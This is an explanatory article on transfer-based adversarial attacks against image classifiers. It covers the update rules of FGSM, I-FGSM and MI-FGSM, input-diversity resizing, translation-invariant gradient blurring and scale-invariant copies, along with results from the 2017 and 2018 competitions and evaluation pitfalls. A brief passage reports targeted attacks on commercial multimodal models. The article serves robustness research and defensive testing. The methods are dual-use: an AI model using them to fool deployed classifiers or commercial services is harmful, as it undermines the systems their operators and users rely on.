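# Changing the target class or the input to make adversarial examples transfer

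## Transfer attacks, target labels and input transformations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. For an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, the alteration is usually a faint pattern spread over all the pixels, and a person still sees the original picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Random noise causes far fewer wrong answers than a computed perturbation, even when the noise is much larger. The perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), is the most that the attacker may change any one pixel.

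Many adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image computed to fool one classifier also fools another with a different design or different training data. An attacker can therefore compute the image entirely on a surrogate model, which they know completely, and then use it against a victim model whose internals they have never seen. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives the target class, which the attacker picks in advance.

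Researchers have tried to improve transfer by changing nearly every part of the computation, including the target label and how the attacker transforms the image (for example, by randomly resizing it) before the surrogate processes it.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the victim model, including its weights and gradients. All other attacks are black-box, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides them by what the attacker can observe. Some attackers query the victim and see its scores, others see only the predicted label, and transfer attackers see no output from the victim.

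Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, considered this last case the most realistic. Their attacker knows the form of the input (pixels, for images), collects data resembling the victim's and trains a surrogate on it. In their experiment on handwritten digits, victim and surrogate learned from separate sets of 5,900 images, and the surrogate never received a label from the victim. Experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, tend to make the attack easier, because researchers use one published network as the surrogate and others as victims, and these networks have largely learned from the same photographs.

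Defenders run such attacks too. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) presented its attack as a way to check a model's robustness before deployment. A white-box test gives the worst case, but a company that keeps its weights private also needs to know how its model fares against attackers who lack them. For this reason, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) tested 23 transfer attacks against 11 defences, including the commercial service Google Cloud Vision. A high success rate proves a weakness, but a low one may only mean that the attack was poor, so defenders have reason to include strong transfer attacks in their tests.

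### Three update rules

Most of the methods build on three formulas. Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its true label and $f$ the surrogate model. The loss $L(f(x), y)$ increases as the surrogate assigns less probability to $y$; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is $-\log p(y \mid x)$. Training changes the model's weights to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

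Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$$

The sign function reduces each nonzero entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, so the corresponding pixel value changes by the full budget, however little it affects the loss. The budget limits each value separately, so changing one less would not allow a larger change to another. If the loss were a linear function of the pixel values, no other perturbation within the budget would raise it more. The small changes add up because an image has so many values (150,528 in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels).

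The loss is not a straight line over the whole budget, though. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. Later papers call this I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\}, \quad x_0 = x$$

Here $t$ is the step number and $\alpha$ is the step size. The clipping function keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step, and their rule for the number of steps gives 20 when ε is 16. They kept ε at 16 or less because people see such perturbations as slight noise, if they notice them at all, and 16 has remained the common choice.

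I-FGSM beats FGSM easily on the surrogate and often does worse on everything else. Dong and colleagues added momentum to repair this, and called the result MI-FGSM:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The vector $g$, which starts at zero, is a running total of past gradients, and the image moves along the signs of that total instead of the signs of the latest gradient. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the past survives. At $\mu = 0$ the rule is I-FGSM again; at $\mu = 1$ all earlier gradients count equally, and success on unseen models peaked near that value. Dividing by the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute entries, puts the gradients of different steps on one scale. Dong and colleagues set $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ for $T$ steps, so that the total movement cannot exceed the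 budget. (In this fraction $T$ is a number of steps; elsewhere below it stands for a transformation.)

The table gives their untargeted success rates in per cent. The surrogate is Inception v3, the budget is 16, and the two iterative methods run for ten steps. The last column shows results for a victim whose training data included adversarial examples.

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
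|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 4.8 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 7.8 |

Dong and colleagues argue that FGSM underfits because its one long step relies on a linear approximation that fails at that distance. I-FGSM overfits because it climbs greedily to a nearby peak of the surrogate's loss, which may not exist in other models. Momentum, they argue, carries the image past such peaks. They found that successive updates pointed in more similar directions under MI-FGSM than under I-FGSM. As the number of steps rose from one to ten, I-FGSM's success against victim models fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. They also mention another possible explanation, that steadier directions change more pixels by a large amount, which makes the overall perturbation larger within the same per-pixel limit.

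### Where the label and the transformation enter

The formulas so far push the image away from its true label. For a targeted attack the attacker puts the target class $y^t$ into the loss and turns the plus into a minus:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y^t))\}$$

The loss for the target class is $-\log p(y^t \mid x)$, so lowering it raises the probability of that class. Targeted MI-FGSM therefore accumulates the gradients of this loss and subtracts each step from the input.

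Targeted and untargeted attacks differ in more than the sign of the step. An untargeted step only has to lower the probability of the true label, so the image can end up in any nearby class. Kurakin and colleagues complained that this leads to "uninteresting misclassifications", such as one breed of sled dog taken for another. With 1,000 classes, a targeted attack must produce one specific label, while any of the 999 wrong labels counts as an untargeted success. Any example that makes the victim model output the target class is therefore also an untargeted success, but the reverse is seldom true, which is why *Everywhere Attack* (2025) calls targeted attacks strictly more difficult.

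An early result gave some reason to hope that specific wrong labels would transfer too. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep network for handwritten digits and tested them on a simpler linear classifier (softmax regression). When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. But there are only nine wrong digits, and the attack did not aim for a particular one.

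The transformation enters inside the surrogate's input. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, write the general attack in a form equivalent to

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_T\left[L(f(T(x+\delta)), y)\right]$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, the condition below "max" keeps every pixel within the budget, and $\mathbb{E}_T$ is an average over random draws of the transformation $T$. Without the average and the separate symbol for the perturbation, this is $L(f(T(x)), y)$. The attacker can adjust $y$, with the matching sign, and can adjust $T$, and either choice leaves the other free. If $T$ does nothing, the ordinary attack returns.

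In practice, the attacker draws a fresh $T$ at each step, such as the random resizing and padding in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018). The surrogate processes the transformed image, and the attacker computes the gradient back through both the surrogate and $T$ to the untransformed pixels, so $T$ normally has to be differentiable. The update then proceeds as before. The finished example is $x + \delta$, without $T$ applied.

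Dong and colleagues compared making an adversarial example to training a model. The image corresponds to the model, the surrogates to the training data, and transfer to performance on new data. In this analogy, $T$ is data augmentation, the standard practice of training on shifted or resized copies of images so that a model does not memorise accidents of its training set. Gu and colleagues group attacks that use $T$ under that name. The analogy makes it plausible that $T$ helps against a victim that never applies it, but does not prove that any given transformation works. Transfer attacks can also change more than $y$ and $T$. Wang and colleagues sort over a hundred of them into six families, one of which is input transformations. Other families replace the loss, combine several surrogates or alter how gradients pass through the network.

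### A linear example

An example with three pixels and two linear models shows how a perturbation can lose some of its effect between surrogate and victim. Suppose the surrogate's loss has the gradient (3, −1, 0.5) and the victim's has (2, −2, −1). The attacker sees only the surrogate's gradient and takes one step of 0.1 along its signs, which gives the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). Each pixel changes each model's loss by the pixel's step times that model's gradient entry for it.

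| Pixel | Step | Surrogate's gradient | Change in surrogate's loss | Victim's gradient | Change in victim's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | 3 | +0.30 | 2 | +0.20 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −1 | +0.10 | −2 | +0.20 |
| 3 | +0.1 | 0.5 | +0.05 | −1 | −0.10 |
| Total | | | +0.45 | | +0.30 |

An attacker who could see the victim's gradient would have moved the third pixel the other way and raised the victim's loss by 0.50. The transfer attack raises it by 0.30. The 0.20 difference comes entirely from the third pixel, where the surrogate's slope was weakest and the attacker's change raised the surrogate's loss by only 0.05.

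The transfer literature would call this lost part overfitting to the surrogate, because the attacker fitted the perturbation to a slope that the surrogate has and the victim lacks. Demontis and colleagues, whose analysis the example follows, use a more neutral term, the alignment of the two gradients. They show that when the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, the share of the possible gain that transfers equals the cosine of the angle between the gradients. In the example that share would be about 0.78, compared with 0.60 under the per-pixel budget. "Alignment" is the more exact word, since two models' gradients can differ at a pixel without either model having a quirk. "Overfitting" fits best when the slope is a quirk of one surrogate or of one exact placement of the image.

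A transformation could help in that second case. Suppose the surrogate's slope at the third pixel averages −0.2 across many resized copies of the picture, instead of 0.5, while the other two slopes don't change. The attacker now moves the third pixel down. On the original picture, the surrogate's loss rises by only 0.35, less than before, and the victim's rises by the full 0.50. If the average had stayed positive, the extra computation would have made no difference.

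Goodfellow and colleagues had used the same geometry to explain why adversarial examples transfer at all. A perturbation only needs to be large enough and have a positive dot product (0.30 in the example) with the victim model's gradient, rather than reach an exact point.

### The usual test

Most papers on image classifiers now use nearly the same set-up, which Wang and colleagues adopt for their benchmark. It has 1,000 "ImageNet-compatible" images from a 2017 competition at the machine-learning conference NIPS, each with a true label and an assigned target label. The budget is 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and each step moves a pixel by 1.6. Untargeted attacks run for 10 steps, just enough to reach the edge of the budget, and targeted attacks run for 300. Those 300 steps could add up to thirty times the budget, so a targeted attack needs clipping to keep the perturbation within its limits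 and spends most of the run rearranging it there.

Running targeted attacks for 300 steps became a convention later. *SoK* (2023), a critical review of black-box evaluations, found that untargeted attacks customarily used 10 steps and that targeted attacks had no standard; its own targeted tests used 40. Zhao, Liu and Larson had already argued in *On Success and Simplicity* (2020) that runs of a few steps stop targeted attacks before they converge. Longer runs have since spread beyond attacks on classifiers. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which attacks six commercial models that take both images and text, reports a mean targeted success of 69.5% at 100 steps, 85.5% at 300 and 84.5% at 500. The gain from 100 to 300 steps is clear, but the difference between 300 and 500 is six image pairs out of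 600, too few to show that 300 is better. A real transfer attacker could not tune the number of steps on the victim model, because the attacker gets no output from it.

Papers calculate the attack success rate over different sets of images. Dong and colleagues used only images that all seven of their models classified correctly before the attack. Wang and colleagues divide the number of adversarial examples that the victim mislabels by the total number, with no condition on the clean image. Gu and colleagues define a "fooling rate" whose denominator contains only the examples that fool the surrogate.

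The untargeted success rate can depend heavily on which images are counted. Suppose a victim model mislabels 200 of 1,000 clean images, still mislabels them after the attack, and gets another 240 wrong because of it. The success rate is 44% over all the images, but 30% over the 800 that the victim classified correctly before the attack. Counting all the images therefore makes a less accurate victim look easier to attack, even if the perturbations do no more harm to it.

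Counting only examples that fool the surrogate favours attacks that are weak on the surrogate, and can reverse a ranking. In Dong and colleagues' figures, FGSM fooled the surrogate, Inception v3, on 72.3% of images and Inception v4 on 28.2%. Counting only the images that fooled Inception v3 could raise FGSM's score on Inception v4 to as much as 39%, if every image that fooled Inception v4 also fooled Inception v3. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on 100% of images, so its score would stay at 22.8%. The victim's errors on clean images affect targeted rates much less, because such an error counts only when the predicted class is the target class.

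## 2016 to 2020: chosen labels fail to transfer, and random resizing enters the attack

Early transfer experiments mostly used small data sets with few labels, such as handwritten digits. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) moved to ImageNet. They got very different results when they tested whether a perturbation still fools a second large network and whether that network then gives the label the attacker chose.

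### One surrogate, then four

Liu and colleagues used five published networks: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three residual networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152). They took 100 photographs that all five classified correctly and, for each, chose by hand a target class far in meaning from the true one. For example, the target for a pug was "sea lion".

They computed each example with 100 steps of Adam, an optimiser that people normally use to train networks, and set no per-pixel budget. Instead they measured the size of the perturbation by its root mean square deviation (RMSD), where $N$ is the number of pixel values:

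$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(x^{adv}_i - x_i)^2}$$

Perturbations with an RMSD below 2 fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly, so the researchers raised the optimiser's learning rate until the RMSD reached about 23. That is large by later standards, since an attack that can change each pixel value by at most 16 can't have an RMSD above 16.

At that size, untargeted examples fooled the victims on 61% to 95% of the images, depending on the pair of networks. Targeted examples produced the target class on the surrogate every time, but on the victims only 0% to 4% of the time. Across all twenty pairs of surrogate and victim, they succeeded on the victim in 31 of 2,000 attempts. Larger perturbations did not help. When success only required the target class to be among the victim's five highest-ranked labels, the best rate was still only 10%.

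One-step attacks did even worse, since most of their targeted examples missed the target class even on the surrogate, whatever the size of the perturbation. A one-step attack moves the image along a single line, and few labels lie on that line. Liu and colleagues perturbed a photograph of an anemone fish across a plane, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other, and recorded each network's predictions. Each network predicted at most 21 of the 1,000 labels across the whole plane.

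Targeted transfer improved when they attacked four networks at once and kept the fifth as the victim. With $p_i(y^t \mid x)$ for the probability that surrogate $i$ gives the target class, the attack minimised

$$-\log\left(\sum_{i=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4}\, p_i(y^t \mid x^{adv})\right)$$

The table gives the share of images, in per cent, on which each victim predicted the target class.

| Victim | Best single surrogate | Four surrogates |
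|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 46 |
| ResNet-101 | 2 | 43 |
| ResNet-152 | 4 | 38 |
| VGG-16 | 2 | 24 |
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 11 |

The four-surrogate perturbations were larger, with an RMSD of about 30, which complicates the comparison. But larger perturbations had not helped the single-surrogate attack, so size alone probably doesn't explain the jump. Similar architectures may explain some of it. Each ResNet victim had two other ResNets among its surrogates, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no closely related surrogate and gave the lowest rates. However, in the untargeted tests with one surrogate, ResNets did not consistently transfer better to other ResNets. The attack also sometimes failed on its own surrogates, where success ranged from 63% to 99%. The loss depends only on the average probability, so it can be low while one of the four networks still predicts another class.

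Untargeted attacks had less room to improve. With four surrogates, the victim models classified at most 6% of the images correctly, and the RMSD was only about 17.

Liu and colleagues also looked for a geometric explanation of transfer. The cosines between their ImageNet networks' gradients were close to zero, so a tiny step along one network's gradient should barely change another's loss. This does not fit easily with the earlier explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed transfer to perturbations that line up with the victim's gradient. The networks' decision boundaries, where the predicted label changes, matched much better. Around the anemone fish image, the regions where the networks still gave the true label had similar outlines, so a perturbation large enough to leave one region would often leave the others too.

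A targeted example has to leave the original class's region and land inside the target class's region. One such example was computed on four surrogate networks, leaving out ResNet-101. The surrogates' regions for the target class overlapped well, while ResNet-101's region for that class was in the same place but much smaller. This is only one picture on one plane, but it fits the numbers in the table.

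The team then sent images to Clarifai.com, a commercial classification service whose model, training data and labels they did not know. They judged the answers by eye. Of the targeted examples computed on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to the true class, but only 2% received labels close to the target. For examples computed on four surrogates, the figures were 76% and 18%.

### The 2017 competition

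The NIPS 2017 competition, which Google Brain organised, had separate tracks for targeted and untargeted attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the organisers ran 65 targeted and 91 untargeted attacks against 107 defences on 5,000 secret images. They drew the perturbation budget for each batch of 100 images from 4, 8, 12 and 16, and gave each attack 500 seconds per batch. The best untargeted attack succeeded in 78% of its attempts and the best targeted attack in 40%. Every targeted attack met at least one defence against which it never produced the target class.

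Even the 40% overstates how well the labels transferred. The winning team, TsAIL, which had developed MI-FGSM, saw no transfer in its own targeted tests, so it aimed at several widely used public networks. Many entrants had built their defences on those same networks, which made a hit on such a defence close to a white-box hit. The third-place team, FatFingers, tested ten-step targeted attacks between single models and found hit rates near zero, although the same images did lower the victim models' accuracy.

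Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, had already used random transformations in an untargeted attack. At each step, the attack passed the image through a few random projective transformations, which can rotate, stretch or tilt it, and averaged the gradients over these copies and over several surrogates. Huang knew of no earlier work that had explicitly described using such transformations against image classifiers. At a budget of 16, the examples fooled Inception v4 on 91.7% of images and two adversarially trained networks on 62.8% and 58.1%. None of these three networks was among the surrogates.

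For the targeted track, Huang removed the random transformations because they severely reduced success even on the surrogates. With them, the networks typically gave a wrong label other than the target class. Random transformations seemed to suit only untargeted attacks.

### Random resizing as a defence

The second-placed defence also relied on random transformations. Cihang Xie and four colleagues put two layers in front of an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. The first resized the image to a random size from 310 to 330 pixels a side. The second padded it with zeros to 331 by 331, placing it at a random position. An image of 310 pixels a side has 22 × 22 = 484 possible positions. The defence made 30 random versions of each image, flipped each version with probability 0.5, and averaged the network's predictions over them.

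The team reasoned that iterative attacks overfit a perturbation to one network, so a small change in size or position may destroy the perturbation's structure. The attacker also can't know which random version the defence will use. Neither of the added layers required retraining. In the competition the defence averaged 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the same network without the layers, but it classified only 25% of images correctly against the most effective attack.

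The competition makes it less clear how well the defense holds up against attackers who know about its layers, because the attackers there didn't know about them. Xie's team reported that informed attackers still could not break it completely. *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018) cites later work that found it was not robust against white-box attacks.

### Input diversity as an algorithm

If resizing weakens a perturbation, an attacker can resize during the attack and keep only what survives. The five members of the defence team, with two others, turned the defence around in this way in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. Their attack, DI, repeats three operations:

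1. With probability $p$, resize the current image to a random size from 299 to 329 pixels a side and pad it with zeros, at a random position, to 330 by 330. With probability $1-p$, leave it alone.
2. Compute the surrogate's loss on the result, and take the gradient back through the padding and resizing to the pixels of the untransformed image.
3. Update that image with I-FGSM or MI-FGSM, and clip it to the budget.

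With momentum, $\nabla_x L(f(T(x_t; p)), y)$ replaces the ordinary gradient in the MI-FGSM rule, where $T(x_t; p)$ is the result of the first operation. At $p = 0$ this is plain MI-FGSM. DI draws one transformation per step, where Huang had averaged several, so a step takes little more computation than before. The momentum term then combines gradients from different sizes and positions over the run. Earlier work had also optimised adversarial examples over random transformations, but to make them keep working in the physical world against a known model, whereas Xie's team wanted them to transfer to unknown models. They also tried rotation and flipping, and found that resizing with padding transferred best.

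Their tests were untargeted and used a budget of 15, on 5,000 images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. With Inception v3 as the only surrogate, DI raised I-FGSM's success against Inception v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%, and MI-FGSM's from 36.6% to 63.9%. DI did not reduce success on the surrogate, which all four attacks fooled on 99.9% of images. Adversarially trained victims remained hard to fool. Against the strongest of them, DI raised MI-FGSM's success only from 4.7% to 7.0%.

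DI showed a drawback when the team attacked six networks at once and held out the seventh. The table gives results in per cent for MI-FGSM ($p = 0$) and the default setting of DI ($p = 0.5$, with momentum).

| Held-out victim | Surrogates, p = 0 | Surrogates, p = 0.5 | Victim, p = 0 | Victim, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 96.9 | 90.1 | 71.4 | 80.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 96.8 | 89.3 | 55.6 | 70.9 |
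| Inception v3, adversarially trained with two other models | 96.8 | 92.8 | 22.8 | 44.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 94.6 | 94.9 | 15.8 | 39.4 |

As the team raised $p$ from 0 to 1, attack success fell on the surrogates and rose on the held-out networks. The first small increases in $p$ greatly improved success on the held-out networks and reduced it only slightly on the surrogates. At $p = 1$ the surrogates never receive the untransformed image, even though that is the image the attacker will submit. The team advised $p = 1$ against a victim unlike any known network, and a moderate value when the victims might include known ones. Taking more steps or smaller steps recovered some of the lost success on the surrogates.

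An attacker who cares only about transfer would accept this loss, since success on the surrogate is of no use to them in itself. The loss mattered in the competition because so many defences contained public networks. For their final test, the team used the same eight surrogates and number of steps as the 2017 winner, set $p$ to 0.4, and attacked the competition's three best defences and three of its official baselines.

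| Victim | MI-FGSM | DI with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising network (1st) | 14.9 | 20.0 |
| Random resizing and padding (2nd) | 45.7 | 69.8 |
| Compression, rotation, shifting and zooming (3rd) | 46.6 | 64.4 |
| Three baseline networks, mean | 97.1 | 94.5 |
| Mean of all six | 66.4 | 73.0 |

The last row gives the paper's main result, an average success rate of 73.0%. This is 6.6 points above the 66.4% that the team measured when it reran the top competition entry, whose official result was 64.2%. But all three baseline networks were among the eight surrogates, so half of the average measures white-box success, and the 73.0% overstates how well the attack transfers. The 6.6 points also understate the improvement in transfer, because the mean rose by almost 16 points on the three actual defences, from 35.7% to 51.4%, but fell slightly on the baselines.

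The largest gain, 24 points, came against the team's own defence, which runs on one of the surrogates and resizes and pads images just as the attack does, so DI was in effect optimised against it. DI still gained 18 points against the third-placed defence, which used quite different transformations, so the benefit did not depend entirely on that overlap. The team offered only a hypothesis for why DI works, that networks trained on the same photographs have similar decision boundaries. Tests of that hypothesis, and the finding that DI can fail on robust surrogates, came after 2020.

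### Random resizing with a target class

Sharma and colleagues tried DI in targeted attacks for CAAD 2018, although Huang's result had suggested it would be useless for such attacks. The competition had nearly the same rules as the one in 2017. The budget was 32, twice the usual maximum, but attacks had only one second per image, enough for about ten steps with a group of surrogates.

They took the targeted attack that had won in 2017 and added random resizing and padding at every step. Before submitting, they ignored the time limit and tried different numbers of steps. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images that each network classified as the target class. NASNet was not one of the surrogates.

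| Attack | Steps | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 (surrogate) | NASNet (victim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 10 | 99.7 | 87.4 | 0.12 |
| No transformation | 1,000 | 100 | 96.4 | 0.52 |
| Random resizing and padding | 10 | 73.5 | 17.9 | 0.86 |
| Random resizing and padding | 100 | 97.4 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
| Random resizing and padding | 500 | 100 | 82.2 | 50.3 |
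| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 | 100 | 91.7 | 71.5 |

At ten steps, the results match Huang's. The transformation weakens the attack even on its surrogates, and nothing transfers. With more steps, white-box success recovers and the target class transfers to NASNet. This is probably because a random transformation changes the problem a little at each step, so the attack needs more steps to find a perturbation that produces the target class at many sizes and positions. Huang had also worked under a time limit and may have stopped too early.

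Extra steps or the transformation alone barely improved transfer, but together they raised the transfer rate from about 0.1% to over 70%. These results used a budget of 32, so they can't be compared with later results at 16, but the rows in the table can be compared with each other because they all used the same budget. The best setting also reached 68.9% against the denoising defence that had won in 2017, where the attack without the transformation scored zero.

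A thousand steps took about a hundred times longer than the rules allowed, so the team instead blurred the gradient before each step with a Gaussian filter, which replaces every entry with a weighted average of its neighbours. With ten steps and no resizing, this raised success on NASNet from 0.12% to 29.6% and lowered success on the adversarially trained surrogate only from 87.4% to 82.4%. Blurring and random resizing together reached 45.9% on NASNet, but white-box success on the same surrogate fell to 72.7%. The final entry used both, with $p = 0.5$ and five adversarially trained surrogates, and won the targeted track.

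Sharma and colleagues had hoped a smoother gradient would give a more general perturbation, but wrote that they did not really understand why the blur worked so well.

### Smoothing as an average over shifted images

A derivation for the same operation came the following spring. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, started from the observation that defended networks base their predictions on different parts of the picture from ordinary networks. A perturbation that depends less on exact position, they argued, should transfer better to such defences. They therefore set out to attack many shifted copies of the image at once:

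$$\max_{x^{adv}} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, L(f(T_{ij}(x^{adv})), y)$$

Here $T_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ pixels along one axis and $j$ along the other, $i$ and $j$ each range from $-k$ to $k$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of that shifted copy. With $k = 7$ there are 15 × 15 = 225 copies, so each step requires 225 gradients.

The translation-invariant attack gets by with one. Write $G(z)$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the surrogate's input when that input is $z$. By the chain rule, the gradient for a shifted copy is the surrogate's gradient at the shifted image, moved back by the same distance. Leaving aside the edges of the image, the full sum is exactly

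$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\big(G(T_{ij}(x))\big)$$

Now assume that the shift hardly changes the surrogate's gradient, so that $G(T_{ij}(x)) \approx G(x)$. Every term then contains the same gradient, moved by a different distance:

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\big(G(x)\big) = W * G(x)$$

A weighted sum of shifted copies of one array is a convolution, written $*$, and the kernel $W$ is a small grid of the weights. The attacker computes one gradient, blurs it with $W$ and takes the usual step. With I-FGSM, the update is $x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(W * G(x_t))$. Momentum and DI can be added as before.

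Dong and colleagues justified the assumption by noting that convolutional networks tend to recognise an object wherever it appears. They limited the shifts to 10 pixels and checked on 1,000 images that the average loss stayed nearly the same within that range. This check doesn't prove the assumption, because the derivation requires the gradients to agree pixel by pixel, which similar losses don't guarantee.

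A row of five pixels shows the difference. Suppose the gradient at the original picture is (0, 0, 6, 0, 0), and the attack gives equal weight to a shift of one pixel left, no shift, and a shift of one pixel right.

- If the gradient stays where it is when the picture moves, as the derivation assumes, moving it back gives (0, 0, 0, 6, 0), (0, 0, 6, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0, 0, 0). The average is (0, 2, 2, 2, 0), which is the blurred gradient.
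- If the surrogate's loss is exactly the same wherever the picture lies, the gradient moves with the picture. Moving it back restores (0, 0, 6, 0, 0) each time, and so the average is the original gradient with no blur at all.

The approximation therefore holds when the gradient's pattern stays at fixed pixel positions as the image shifts. Under perfect translation invariance, the pattern would move with the image. The two cases agree only when the gradient is already so smooth that moving it a few pixels changes little, in which case blurring it also changes little. The measurements of the loss do not show how close real surrogates come to the first case. So the attack's success is good evidence that blurring the gradient helps, but weaker evidence that it helps by imitating an average over shifts.

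Dong and colleagues attacked four ordinarily trained networks at once, with a budget of 16, and tested the untargeted examples on eight defences. Adding the blur raised the average success rate of DI with momentum from 62% to 82%. None of the defended networks was among the surrogates, so this is a cleaner test of transfer than the one behind DI's 73.0% average. The gain was much smaller against a defence that compressed the image as a JPEG file, where success rose only from 82.5% to 83.4%. The average gain also fell to about 12 points when they limited the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel.

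The choice of kernel also mattered. With Inception v3 as the only surrogate, DI with a Gaussian kernel fooled one adversarially trained network on 46.9% of images, against 32.6% with equal weights. Success against defences rose with kernel size up to about 15 by 15, then levelled off. Against ordinary networks, the team used a 7 by 7 kernel and found much smaller gains in most cases. The success rate of examples made on Inception v3 rose from 73.8% to 75.2% against Inception v4 and by about 12 points against VGG-16. For a few pairs of networks, the rate fell slightly.

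### Averaging over dimmed copies

The next transformation left every pixel in place. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, multiplied all the pixel values by a constant, which makes the picture darker. The "scale" in the name of their scale-invariant attack refers to brightness and has nothing to do with size. With $m$ copies, the attack maximises

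$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} L\left(f\left(\frac{x^{adv}}{2^i}\right), y\right)$$

They used five copies of the image, at full, one-half, one-quarter, one-eighth and one-sixteenth brightness. At each step the attacker computes a gradient for every copy, averages the five gradients and uses the result to update the image.

Lin and colleagues chose this transformation because it barely changed the networks' losses. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the average loss of four networks stayed about the same for factors between 0.1 and 1.3. The darkest copy, at 0.0625, lies just outside that range. They could not explain this stability but suggested that batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values, might be the cause.

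Their general idea was "model augmentation". If a transformation $T$ preserves the loss, then $f(T(x))$ gives the attacker an additional model that classifies about as well as $f$, without any extra training. Several such models replace the group of surrogates that Liu and colleagues had needed.

The idea has a limit, for the same reason as with shifts. If $T$ preserved the loss exactly for every possible image, $L(f(T(x)), y)$ and $L(f(x), y)$ would be the same function of $x$, with the same gradient, and the extra model would add nothing. A useful transformation has to change the gradient while keeping the loss roughly the same. Lin and colleagues' stability test checks whether the loss stays roughly the same, but only the attack results provide evidence about whether the gradient changes.

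Most of their results combine the dimmed copies with Nesterov momentum, a variant of momentum that computes the gradient slightly ahead, at the point towards which the accumulated gradient is already carrying the image. One comparison isolates the copies. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the untargeted success rates in per cent were:

| Victim | Nesterov momentum | With dimmed copies |
|---|---|---|
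| Inception v4 | 52.6 | 76.0 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 51.4 | 73.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 41.0 | 67.6 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained with two other models | 12.9 | 31.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 6.4 | 17.4 |

The copies helped against every victim, but each step needed five gradients instead of one. The comparison doesn't include an attack that uses the same amount of computation in another way, such as five random resizings per step.

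The methods worked better in combination. Lin and colleagues combined the dimmed copies and Nesterov momentum with DI and the blur, and attacked four ordinary networks at once. Against six defences, including the three best from 2017, their average success rate was 90.3%, compared with 75.6% for DI and the blur alone and 38.9% for plain MI-FGSM, the 2017 winner. These attacks were also untargeted.

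### Resizing at several scales

Two methods from 2020 returned to resizing. DI gives the surrogate a padded image that is larger than the original. Resized-diverse-inputs also resizes and pads the image at random, but then shrinks it back to its original dimensions. The diversity ensemble method (DEM) does this at several scales within each step and combines the gradients before updating the image, whereas DI relies on momentum to mix different sizes across steps. As with the dimmed copies, this multiplies the number of gradients per step, so a higher success rate than DI's could come from the variety of scales, the additional computation, or both.

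## 2020 to 2023: new losses and longer optimisation make chosen labels transfer

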